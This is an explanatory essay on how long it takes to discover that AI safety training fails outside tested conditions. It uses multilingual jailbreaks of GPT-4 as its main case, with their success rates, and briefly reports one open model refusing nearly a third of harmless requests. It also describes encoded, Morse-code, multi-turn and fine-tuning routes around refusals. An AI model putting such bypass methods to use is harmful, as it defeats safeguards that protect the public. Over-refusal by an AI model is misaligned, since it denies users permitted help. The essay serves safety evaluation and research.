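# How Long Failures of AI Safety Techniques to Generalize Go Unnoticed, and Why

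## What does it mean for AI safety training to fail to generalize?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but answered 53% of the same requests in Zulu.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse such requests, and the training worked in English but did not carry over to a language that the model could read and write well enough to be useful. In machine learning, a system generalizes when what it learned from its training examples holds for other cases. Here, a generalization failure is a case where a model behaves safely under tested conditions but not under others in which it remains capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a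 system will be in the world.

### How developers train a model, and what safety training adds

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its internal settings, called weights, when its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming and many languages, along with whatever the text contained about fraud or explosives. It doesn't consistently answer questions, let alone refuse some of them.

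The second stage, post-training, supplies those habits. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in March 2023, describes the steps. People wrote model answers, which GPT-4 learned to imitate. People then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to produce answers that this model scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It becomes safety training when the developer tells the rankers to favor refusals of certain kinds of request.

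OpenAI added written rules in the form of a multiple-choice rubric. A copy of GPT-4 used it to classify each reply, with categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal and disallowed content, and the classification counted towards the reward. For requests known to be harmless, the model was rewarded for not refusing, because a model that refuses everything is useless. Other methods rely more heavily on written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and compares answers using a list of principles, and in deliberative alignment, it learns to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) names these two methods and human feedback as the ones that have drawn most of the field's attention. "Safety training" means any training after the main training phase that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests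 and act within set limits, so it covers all of these methods.

Developers check the result in two ways. One is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave unsafely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to examine GPT-4, and acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The other way is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that anyone can use to compare models. AdvBench, the benchmark behind the Zulu figure, contains 520 harmful instructions.

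The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies. Researchers judge compliance in different ways. Yong and colleagues read the replies themselves, sorted them into on-topic answers, refusals and unclear cases, and counted only the on-topic answers as compliance. Other researchers use a second language model to judge the replies. Rates from different studies are comparable only to the extent that their test requests and judging methods are.

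### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The most useful account of why safety training fails is *Jailbroken*, published in July 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested GPT-4, its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two causes.

The researchers called one cause "competing objectives". Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but a request can make these aims conflict, so that refusing means disobeying an instruction that looks harmless. The researchers tested this with 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests when asked plainly, and with 25% when the researchers added instructions about the form of the reply that conflicted with refusing. When they reversed those instructions, it complied with none, which is good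 evidence that the conflict, rather than the extra text, caused the increase.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can understand and carry out requests in some conditions where it never saw an example of refusing. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests written in an encoding that represents data as text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them, and it complied with 34% in the most effective version of the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe in this condition only because it could not understand the requests. Any low attack success rate could have the same explanation, so the definition of a generalization failure requires that the model remain capable.

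Mismatched generalization is the more important of the two for how long failures go unnoticed, because a developer who did not think of a condition when collecting safety examples probably did not think of it when writing the tests either.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the size of the mismatch because its training data is public. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and post-training used 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. In the Olmo 3 post-training mixture that Tice and colleagues reused for their own models, only about 150,000 of the 2.15 million example conversations (7%) concerned safety. A language that makes up a tiny share of the pretraining data can still supply enough text for a model to learn from, but the same share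 of 150,000 safety examples may be only a handful, or none.

Safety training can also be narrow in what it teaches. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies to 1,000 harmful requests from Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that half of them opened with the same few words. They then trained a model to give one fixed refusal, and separately to give one fixed sentence unrelated to safety. It learned both within roughly 100 training steps. This suggests that a stock refusal is closer to a reflex than to a judgement about harm. *PsychoSafe* (2026) provides similar evidence from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 fine-tuned for better refusals in five areas of risk. The tuned model complied with almost no requests on a standard benchmark, but it was much less safe than the untuned model against adversarial requests from outside the five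 areas.

Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation as indirect. Nor does the mismatch appear in every model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, put 200 harmful requests to open models in English and in translation, across 60 languages in all:

| Model | Complied, English original | Complied, average over translations | Refused harmless requests |
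|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo shows the pattern that Wei and colleagues described, Qwen does not, and Llama shows the reverse. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, kept refusing harmful requests when they were translated, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, so part of its apparent generalization may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. (Human reviewers disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true figure is probably lower.) Broad pretraining and narrow safety training therefore make a gap likely but not certain, and a developer cannot tell from the English score which case applies. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the Olmo model in the table an overall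 safety score of 89.5, higher than all seven rival models it lists.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because safety training has to cover each new ability. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Fixing one weakness at a time did not look promising either. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play jailbreaks they tried, and even a harmless request presented the same way, but for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other type of jailbreak worked.

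### Four dimensions

A dimension is a condition of use that can vary while the request stays the same. Language is one. Three more have a history long enough to date:

- **Length of conversation.** A test may consist of one message and one reply (single-turn) or of a whole exchange (multi-turn), in which a harmful purpose can emerge by degrees.
- **Further training.** Developers and their customers fine-tune finished models on smaller sets of examples, often for purposes unconnected with safety.
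- **Tool use.** An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The harm may then lie in what it does, where a chat model's harm lies in what it writes.

Further training fits the 2023 account least well because it changes the model itself, whereas in the other three cases only the model's circumstances change. Afterward, the model may comply with a request identical to one it used to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tailored refusals to each request to help them survive further training, and these did survive better than stock phrases. Even so, the share of harmful answers from Mistral 7B, a small model, rose from 11% after safety training to 70% after further fine-tuning on harmless material.

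### Six dates in the life of a failure

"When did people find out?" has several answers, because a failure passes through several stages and different people control them.

1. **The developer deploys the technique.** For GPT-4's safety training this was March 2023.
2. **The dimension becomes testable.** Anyone with access to GPT-4 and a translation service could test other languages at once. Outsiders can test further training only after a developer offers fine-tuning to customers or publishes the model's weights.
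3. **Someone first measures the failure in public.** This requires a rate, or at least a count. A screenshot of one bad answer does not qualify.
4. **The developer acknowledges it.** The developer may have known for some time, since researchers often give private warning. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI of their results before publishing, and Wei and colleagues told both OpenAI and Anthropic.
5. **The developer tests for it routinely,** on each new model and without waiting for an outsider to ask.
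6. **The failure is fixed.**

The discovery lag runs from the later of the first two dates to the third. The remaining dates show whether the discovery changed anything.

In a passage added to the GPT-4 card after its first release, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through requests in Morse code that it refused in English. OpenAI thanked Shane Jones, a software engineer, for being the first to identify this publicly, but did not say how often it happened. Wei and colleagues had already listed Morse code in July 2023 among the ways of disguising a request that can get past safety training. Whether Jones found a new failure or a new instance of an old one, and therefore when the failure was discovered, depends on how broadly one defines it.

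The sixth date is the hardest to determine. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried translated requests on seven commercial models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025. The requests mostly failed when sent as single messages; the highest success rate was 17.4%, for DeepSeek-V3 in Zulu. But the same models gave harmful answers in 53% to 84% of multi-turn conversations in English and 42% to 71% in Swahili. The samples were small (47 requests and 55 conversations), and the conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already worked on other models, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Still, a developer who reran only the single-message translation test would have recorded the language problem as nearly solved.

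A failure can take a long time to be found because nobody suspected it, or because people suspected it but did not measure it. The GPT-4 system card contains a clear example of the second case. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that it had built and tested its safety measures primarily in English, and that there was some evidence they could generalize to other languages, but that they had "not been robustly tested" there. The same card placed custom fine-tuning outside its scope. Wei and colleagues left the effectiveness of multi-turn jailbreaks as an open question.

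A developer may suspect only part of a failure, though. OpenAI's footnote correctly identified language as a source of error, but it predicted that the safety measures might mistake harmless text in other languages for hate speech. Yong and colleagues later found the opposite fault, too little caution. A suspected failure can be checked with a test whose outline is already known, while an unsuspected one requires a wider search, and nobody can say in advance how much work that will take. For language, Google's translation service charged two cents per thousand characters. Most of the work was in reading the replies, since 520 requests in twelve languages produce 6,240 of them.

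## How can the delay before discovery be measured?

The discovery lag is a subtraction:

> lag = date first measured − the later of (technique deployed, dimension testable)

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 on requests written in an encoding. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and anyone with access could send it encoded text from then on, so the technique and the dimension both have a starting date in March. Wei and colleagues published a compliance rate in July, which makes the delay about four months. In other cases, the dimension becomes available after the technique. If a developer starts to offer fine-tuning for a model that has been on sale for a year, the delay is measured from the date of that offer.

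### Choosing the starting date

The delay would be eight months rather than four if counted from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also trained that model to refuse, and anyone could have sent it an encoded request. But a test in November would probably have shown little, since GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read the encoding when Wei and colleagues tried it. Some failures do not exist until models become capable enough in the new condition, and a delay counted from an earlier date includes time when there was no failure to notice.

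The fair response to this objection is to count a dimension as testable only once a model with the safety technique can do useful work in it. This settles the case of encodings, but models usually gain a capability gradually, and two people may reasonably date it a year apart. In that case it is better to report the lag from each date than to pick one. The objection is weakest when the developer advertised the ability, because the developer knew on release day that the model could work in that condition and could have tested its safety there.

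Software engineers face the same choice and have far more data. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it masses of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes and similar errors. OSS-Fuzz, a service run by Google, does this continuously for open-source projects as their code changes. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analyzed 23,907 bugs that the service had found in 316 projects, and reported a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) studied the same service and reported a median of 324 days from introduction to repair. Developers took a median of 2 days to fix a bug once OSS-Fuzz had detected it, so slow repairs do not explain the gap between the two studies.

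Most of the difference comes from the starting date. Ding and Le Goues used the service's own estimate of when the program began to fail. Keller and colleagues worked backward from each repair, through the project's history of changes, to the code that had probably caused the fault, even if a programmer wrote it years before the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Of the 8,114 bugs they could trace, 47% were older than the project's use of the service. (They could trace fewer than a fifth of the 44,102 reports they began with, so the two samples differ as well.)

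The discovery lag resembles the 324-day figure because it starts when a test becomes possible, not when somebody begins testing. The 5-day figure measures how quickly a test that is already running catches a new fault. For a language model, the equivalent of the 5-day figure would be the time between adding Zulu to the test suite and seeing the failure in Zulu, which might be an afternoon.

Often nobody knows when a fault began. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, assumes that each flaw entered the software at the last major release before its discovery. This understates the age of any flaw that survived several releases. Counting from a model's release can cause the same error with language models. Most of the models on which Marx and Dunaiski tested translated requests came out in 2024 and 2025, so counting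 from those releases would give a short lag for a kind of failure that had been described in print since 2023.

Failures can also disappear and return. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, describe a flaw that a programmer introduced into the Linux kernel in 2015. Another change removed it about a year later, without anyone marking it as a security problem, and new code brought it back six months after that. They counted the whole period as one lifetime because some users keep running old versions that contain the flaw. A failure that disappears from one model and reappears in its successor should be counted the same way.

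### A model of the wait

Suppose that people run *r* tests a month in some dimension, that each test has a chance *p* of exposing the failure, and that a tester who has exposed it recognizes and reports it with chance *q*. Reports then arrive at an average rate of *r* × *p* × *q* a month, and the expected wait for the first one, in months, is:

> expected wait = 1 / (*r* × *p* × *q*)

Two invented cases show how it behaves:

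| | Tests a month (*r*) | Chance that a test exposes the failure (*p*) | Chance of recognition and report (*q*) | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous failure, neglected condition | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 20 months |
| Rare failure, well-tested condition | 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 | 20 months |

The conspicuous failure might occur in a language where the few people who try harmful requests are ordinary users with no reason to write up what they see. The wait is the same for both failures, but the remedies differ. A researcher who sends 50 requests in the neglected language and reads the replies will almost certainly find the conspicuous failure the same day. Another 50 requests in the well-tested condition have a 1 in 4,000 chance of exposing the rare failure. To halve the wait for the rare failure, testers would have to send 40,000 requests a month or find a way to forecast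 rare behavior from smaller samples.

If the three quantities stay constant, the waits follow an exponential distribution. With an average of 20 months, half of all such failures surface within about 14 months and one in twenty is still hidden after 60. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes of 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects roughly follow this kind of distribution. Ding and Le Goues also describe their detection times as exponential, but the goodness-of-fit test they cite as support had a p-value of almost zero, which in the usual form of that test is evidence against the fit. A mixture of bugs that are found quickly and bugs that are found slowly seems more likely. In such a mixture, the easy bugs are found first, so the longer a failure has stayed hidden, the longer it will probably stay hidden from then on.

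Their figures for separate kinds of bug show the effects of *p* and *q*. Bugs that the fuzzer ran into constantly had a median detection time of 0.6 days, compared with 3.3 days for others. Flaky bugs, which the same input does not reliably trigger, took 34 days, compared with 4 for others. OSS-Fuzz usually discards a crash that it cannot reproduce and reports a flaky bug only if it appears very often, so *q* is low by design for these bugs. Language models are flaky in this sense because their output is normally partly random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A tester who sees one bad reply and cannot get another may well attribute it to chance.

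Timeouts, where a program runs for far too long, are the most useful example of a neglected dimension. They were the most common kind of bug in the data, with 4,054 instances, but the median time to detect one was 32 days, even after Ding and Le Goues excluded the flaky ones. They suggest this is because fuzzers favor inputs that reach new parts of the code, and a program stuck in a loop doesn't reach any. A common failure can therefore take a long time to find if the search is guided toward something else.

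The model's weakest assumption is that the rates are constant. Ding and Le Goues saw discoveries come in bursts separated by quiet periods. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), a study of about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions, links bug discovery to changes in how much of the code the tests reach. A thousand rewordings of one English request are much closer to one test than to a thousand, so *r* should count only tests that differ in some way that matters.

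### What a clean result proves

Tests can miss a failure that occurs at a low rate. If a model answers a share *f* of harmful requests, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A model that refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench could thus still answer up to 0.6% of such requests. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need 300,000 tests with no harmful replies. The bound assumes that graders notice every harmful reply. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

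The rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the condition that the tests sampled. Olmo 3.1 had no failures on 200 English requests, which puts its failure rate for such requests in English below 1.5%. That bound was valid even though the model did much worse when the requests were translated. A developer who had tested only in English would have had no bound for the other languages, because *n* would have been zero for them.

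### The failures missing from the table

Any list of known lags leaves out the failures that nobody has found yet, which are disproportionately those with long lags. Suppose that ten failures became testable in the same month, with true lags of 2, 4, 6, 10, 16, 24, 40, 60, 90 and 148 months, an average of 40. Someone who compiles a table after three years will see only the first six, so even though every entry is correct, the average will be just over 10 months, about a quarter of the true figure.

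The bias is strongest for new dimensions. If researchers have been able to test agents for only two years, no known failure involving agents can have a lag longer than two years, however slowly researchers find them. A shorter average lag for agents than for languages would therefore not show that researchers had become faster at finding failures.

The remedy is to count the undiscovered failures as well. If the compiler of the table knew that four more failures existed, they could estimate the median delay without waiting for those four to surface. Five of the ten had surfaced by month 16 and the sixth surfaced at month 24, so the median lies between 16 and 24 months. The median of the six known failures alone is 8 months. The Kaplan–Meier method generalizes this approach. It estimates the share of cases still undiscovered after each length of time, using every case for as long as it has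 been observed.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) applied the method to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the public and the software's maker. The research institute RAND had obtained data on 207 of these flaws, and the programs written to exploit them, from a private group it called BUSBY. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and included flaws that were still secret. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. An exponential distribution with the same average would put those cutoffs at 2.0 and 9.6 years, so the simple waiting-time model fits well, apart from some extra early discoveries.

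These years begin when the private group already had the flaw, so they measure how long private knowledge took to become public. The AI counterpart would be how long a failure stays unpublished after a developer, or someone who collects jailbreaks, knows about it. The discovery lag can't separate that time from the time when nobody knew. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on how the government handles such flaws, cautions that the RAND figures come from a small and possibly unusual collection. It adds that the figures record flaws becoming public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about rivals who find the same flaws and also keep them secret.

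### Estimating what remains unfound

AI safety has no list like BUSBY's, but independent rediscovery offers an indirect estimate. Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture, and it works in principle for failures too. Say one team finds 20 failures and another team, working separately, finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team has found two thirds of the other team's failures, so it has probably found about two thirds of everything:

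> estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 25 failures, which leaves about 5 unfound. If they had only 3 failures in common, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still unfound.

The calculation assumes that the two teams' findings are independent, meaning that a failure found by one team is no more likely to be found by the other. This is doubtful in AI safety, because researchers read the same papers, reuse the same benchmarks and test mostly in English. Even teams that have no contact will find the same failures more often than the calculation assumes, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 failures, 20 easy to find and 80 hard to find, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 22. They share about 16, nearly all of them easy ones, and the formula gives a total of about 30 instead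 of 100.

Publication habits can push the estimate the other way. A researcher who rediscovers a known failure has little to publish, so much of the overlap is never recorded. Near-simultaneous discoveries do get published, as happened with the language failure, but they may only mean that a new model led everyone to look in the same place. It is also unclear what counts as one failure, a problem the Morse code case raised earlier. Even in software, which has a public catalog to settle this, Alexopoulos and colleagues found a single entry that covered mistakes made in several Linux Bluetooth drivers over eight years.

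RAND measured rediscovery directly, as the share of BUSBY's secret flaws that others found and published within a given period. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.7% over a year, and the figure for the full 14 years was 40%, so a rediscovery rate means little without its period. Ablon suggested that the low rates could mean either that flaws are so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or that each flaw is hard to find. Capture-recapture cannot distinguish between these explanations. In AI safety, shared habits inflate the overlap between teams' findings, which lowers the estimate of how many failures remain undiscovered. A low estimate would therefore be weak reassurance, but a high one would be a serious warning, provided that teams reported their rediscoveries.

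### How long drugs take to show their harms

Drug-safety studies can avoid part of the selection problem by starting from a list of products instead of a list of harms. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products (32%) had at least one of these events.

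Among the 71 products that had an event, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Like any table of known lags, this figure is flawed because it leaves out later cases, here the 151 products whose first event might still come. Downing and colleagues also estimated that 30.8% of all products were affected within ten years. Because that is less than half, the median wait over all 222 products is more than ten years, if it exists at all, as some drugs may never have an event.

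Researchers could study language models in the same way. They would list every major model released in a given year, pair each model with each dimension, and record whether and when anyone had measured the model's safety on that dimension. The count would include pairs that nobody had tested, which a list of published jailbreaks omits. The method would still miss dimensions that nobody had thought of.

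The measured delay depends as much on which events count as on the starting date. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a study of 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, gives a median delay of only 2.2 years, with 36 of the drugs (69.2%) affected. But it counts ordinary additions to the warnings section of a label, and 33 of the 36 affected drugs had at least one. At most 12 of the 52 would qualify under the three kinds of event that Downing and colleagues used. Boxed warnings are a stricter criterion, and *From Preclinical Promise to Regulatory Reality*, a review of treatments first tested in rodents, cites an earlier finding that half of all new ones came within 7 years of a drug's introduction. The studies cover different drugs, but a longer delay for major warnings is to be expected, because they take more evidence than minor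 ones. A discovery lag would likewise be shorter if it ended with the first screenshot of a bad answer than if it ended with the first measured rate of bad answers.

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from launch to the first published report of a harmful reaction was 8 years for all the drugs and 4 years for those launched after 1960. They attribute the shorter delay to better monitoring, better statistical detection of warning signs and better reporting by doctors. This explanation is plausible, but selection must account for some of the change. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if its harms were discovered and led to its withdrawal within eight years, while one launched in 1955 had almost six decades.

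The median time from the first report to the first withdrawal was a further 6 years. For drugs launched after 1960 it was 3 years, with no consistent decline after that. Drugs whose harms were published sooner were not withdrawn any faster after the report. Onakpoya and colleagues also cite evidence that doctors seldom report suspected reactions. Such underreporting is a low *q* in the waiting-time model, and it can keep a harm hidden for years even when millions of people take the drug.

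### What continuous testing did for software

Keller and colleagues take their 324 days as a sign that OSS-Fuzz shortens the life of bugs, because an earlier estimate for security flaws in open-source software was 438 days. The comparison is rough because OSS-Fuzz classed only about a fifth of its bugs as security problems, and Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that the earlier estimate was a lower bound. They found that vulnerabilities last about 4 years on average, from about 2 years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about 7 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They also found that the lifetimes of memory-related flaws, the kind fuzzers are best known for catching, did not drop significantly after projects adopted fuzzing.

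These results can be reconciled, because better testing can raise the average age of the faults it finds. When a project adopts a new test, it first finds old faults, which are recorded with long lifetimes. The same would happen in AI safety if a developer began to test sixty languages. The developer would discover many failures at once, some of them years old, so the better testing would make the average known lag jump.

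The backlog also distorts trends in the number of discoveries. The systemd project, which maintains a core component of most Linux systems, adopted OSS-Fuzz in 2018. OSS-Fuzz found 58 bugs in systemd that year, 45 in 2019 and 21 in 2020. Keller and colleagues found that the number of bugs discovered declined in 94.6% of 562 projects, but in only 51.9% after they removed the bugs that predated the fuzzing. In most projects, developers were clearing a backlog, and it isn't clear that they were making fewer mistakes. The number of new jailbreaks found in one language could fall for the same reason, or because people stopped looking.

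Continuous testing helps most with new faults. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), which reviews the research on OSS-Fuzz, Zhu and colleagues classed 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found as recently introduced. This is the source of the 5-day median, which is the best evidence in either field that a delay can be cut from years to days. But continuous testing only helps with the kinds of fault that the test can recognize. Keller and colleagues found that only 9.2% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz detected were of a type that also appeared among the security flaws on record for the same project.

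### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A fuzzer detects a fault automatically when the program crashes or fails a check. A harmful answer from a language model produces no comparable signal, so somebody who understands the language has to read and judge it, or trust another model to do so. The fault's date of origin is also harder to establish. Software engineers can often use a dated record of changes to find the edit that caused a fault. A model's weights can't be traced line by line in this way, and retraining changes a great many of them at once. This is one reason to measure the delay from the day a test became possible.

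A drug stays on sale for decades while evidence builds up, but developers replace language models within months or a few years. If finding a model's first serious problem also took a median of 4.2 years, many models would be out of use by then. The finding would still matter if the next model had the same weakness, but someone would have to test for it.

Some delays in medicine are unavoidable, because a side effect that strikes one patient in ten thousand, or appears only after years of treatment, is unlikely to show up in a short trial of a few thousand people. Some failures of language models are that rare, but others are much more common. GPT-4, for example, answered about half of the harmful requests in Zulu. Testing for a failure that common takes hours or days, so nearly all of the delay is time in which nobody ran the test or nobody reported the result.

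## How long did it take to find that safety training fails in some languages?

The first test results appeared five to eleven months after release, depending on the model and on how large a test must be to count. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2023, a journalist published the results of giving ChatGPT seven requests in English and Chinese. In October, three research teams published tests of hundreds or thousands of requests, which together covered 21 languages besides English.

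### What OpenAI had tested before launch

OpenAI knew about this gap in its testing and had reason to expect trouble. In the GPT-4 system card footnote where it acknowledged a lack of robust testing outside English, it also said that most of the pretraining data and most of the safety training data were in English. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could write text in several languages that favored autocratic governments, and that more testing was needed to establish whether the choice of language affected the output.

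OpenAI had already tested what GPT-4 knew in other languages. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the card, shows a sample question from a multiple-choice exam translated into Marathi, Latvian and Welsh, a language it lists with 600,000 speakers. OpenAI could have translated its harmful requests in the same way. It also had time to do so, since it spent seven months evaluating and adjusting GPT-4 after training finished in August 2022.

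### The first counts

The April test came from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Wang (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5 Generates More Disinformation in Chinese than in English*, asked ChatGPT in both languages for seven news articles promoting false claims about China, for example that the US government had staged the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. ChatGPT declined six of the seven in English and wrote all seven in Chinese. If language made no difference, a split that lopsided would turn up about once in 430 tries, so seven requests in each language were enough to show a gap. The test covered only disinformation about China, a subject on which Chinese and English sources differ, and it did not include GPT-4. NewsGuard asked OpenAI for comment and received no reply.

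Yong and colleagues published a much larger test of GPT-4 in October. They used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labeled them by hand. They grouped the languages by how much digital text exists in each, since a model has little text to learn from in a "low-resource" language.

| Language | Group | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
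|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |
| Bengali | Middle | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14% |
| Thai | Middle | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% | 11% |
| Hebrew | Middle | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% | 7% |
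| Ukrainian | Middle | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% | 2% |
| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 7% |
| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Chinese | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The figure usually quoted from Yong and colleagues' study, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages (411 of 520). The same measure was 22% for the middle group and 11% for the high-resource group. It describes the risk from someone who can try several languages and keep whichever reply works. For someone who speaks only one of these languages, the relevant rate is the one for that language. Those single-language rates average 35% in the low-resource group and 3% in the high-resource group.

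The unclear replies matter as much as the harmful ones. In some, GPT-4 repeated phrases or wrote nonsense. In others, it translated the request into English instead of responding to it, or misread a word and wrote a theater script when asked for a computer script. GPT-4 answered a much smaller share of requests in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong. Hmong looked safer mostly because GPT-4 was confused, and a later model with better Hmong and the same safety training could well have answered more of the harmful requests.

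Yong and colleagues also noted that the harmful answers were less detailed than those from a well-known English jailbreak. StrongREJECT, which introduced a benchmark that also scores how useful a harmful answer is, later retested the Scots Gaelic result. According to a summary on the aggregator daily.dev, it found many reported jailbreaks less effective than claimed. The 53% for Zulu is therefore a good measure of how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, but it probably overstates how often the answer would have helped anyone do harm.

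The other two October studies show that neither machine translation nor the choice of benchmark explains the result. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. GPT-4's own replies were unsafe 0.95% of the time in English and an average of 10.2% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For ChatGPT the figures were 0.63% and 14.9%. The share of requests that drew an unsafe reply in at least one of the nine languages was higher, at 27% for GPT-4 and 45% for ChatGPT.

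These rates are much lower than those of Yong and colleagues, mostly because of the choice of languages. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 in Bengali and got 12.7% and 13.3%.

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models in ten of the world's most widely used languages, with 2,800 test items in each. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the items in English, 15.9% on average in the other nine languages and 37.4% in Bengali. All four models were less safe outside English, including Google's PaLM 2 (10.3% unsafe in English, 18.7% in the other languages). ChatGPT judged the replies, and its verdicts were right in 88.5% of a sample that people checked. Errors of that size could distort a comparison between French and German, for example, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 1% in English and 37% in Bengali. The failure affected very large groups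 of people, including native Bengali speakers, who number 285 million according to Deng and colleagues.

### The delay from each starting date

| Starting date | To the small test of ChatGPT in Chinese (April 2023) | To the large tests (October 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 months | 11 months |
| Release of GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 not tested | 7 months |

Which lag to report depends on the failure. For the general claim that ChatGPT's safety training weakened outside English, the lag is five months, because ChatGPT could already write fluent Chinese at release and the April test produced a count. For Bengali, it is eleven months. For Zulu, seven months is the safest figure, because none of the three teams tested ChatGPT in Zulu and it may not have been capable enough in that language. The October teams used June 2023 versions of both models, but counting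 from June would make the lag look shorter only because OpenAI had updated the models.

OpenAI could have tested for this earlier. If it ran no such test privately, it took up to 14 months from August 2022 to find the failure in GPT-4.

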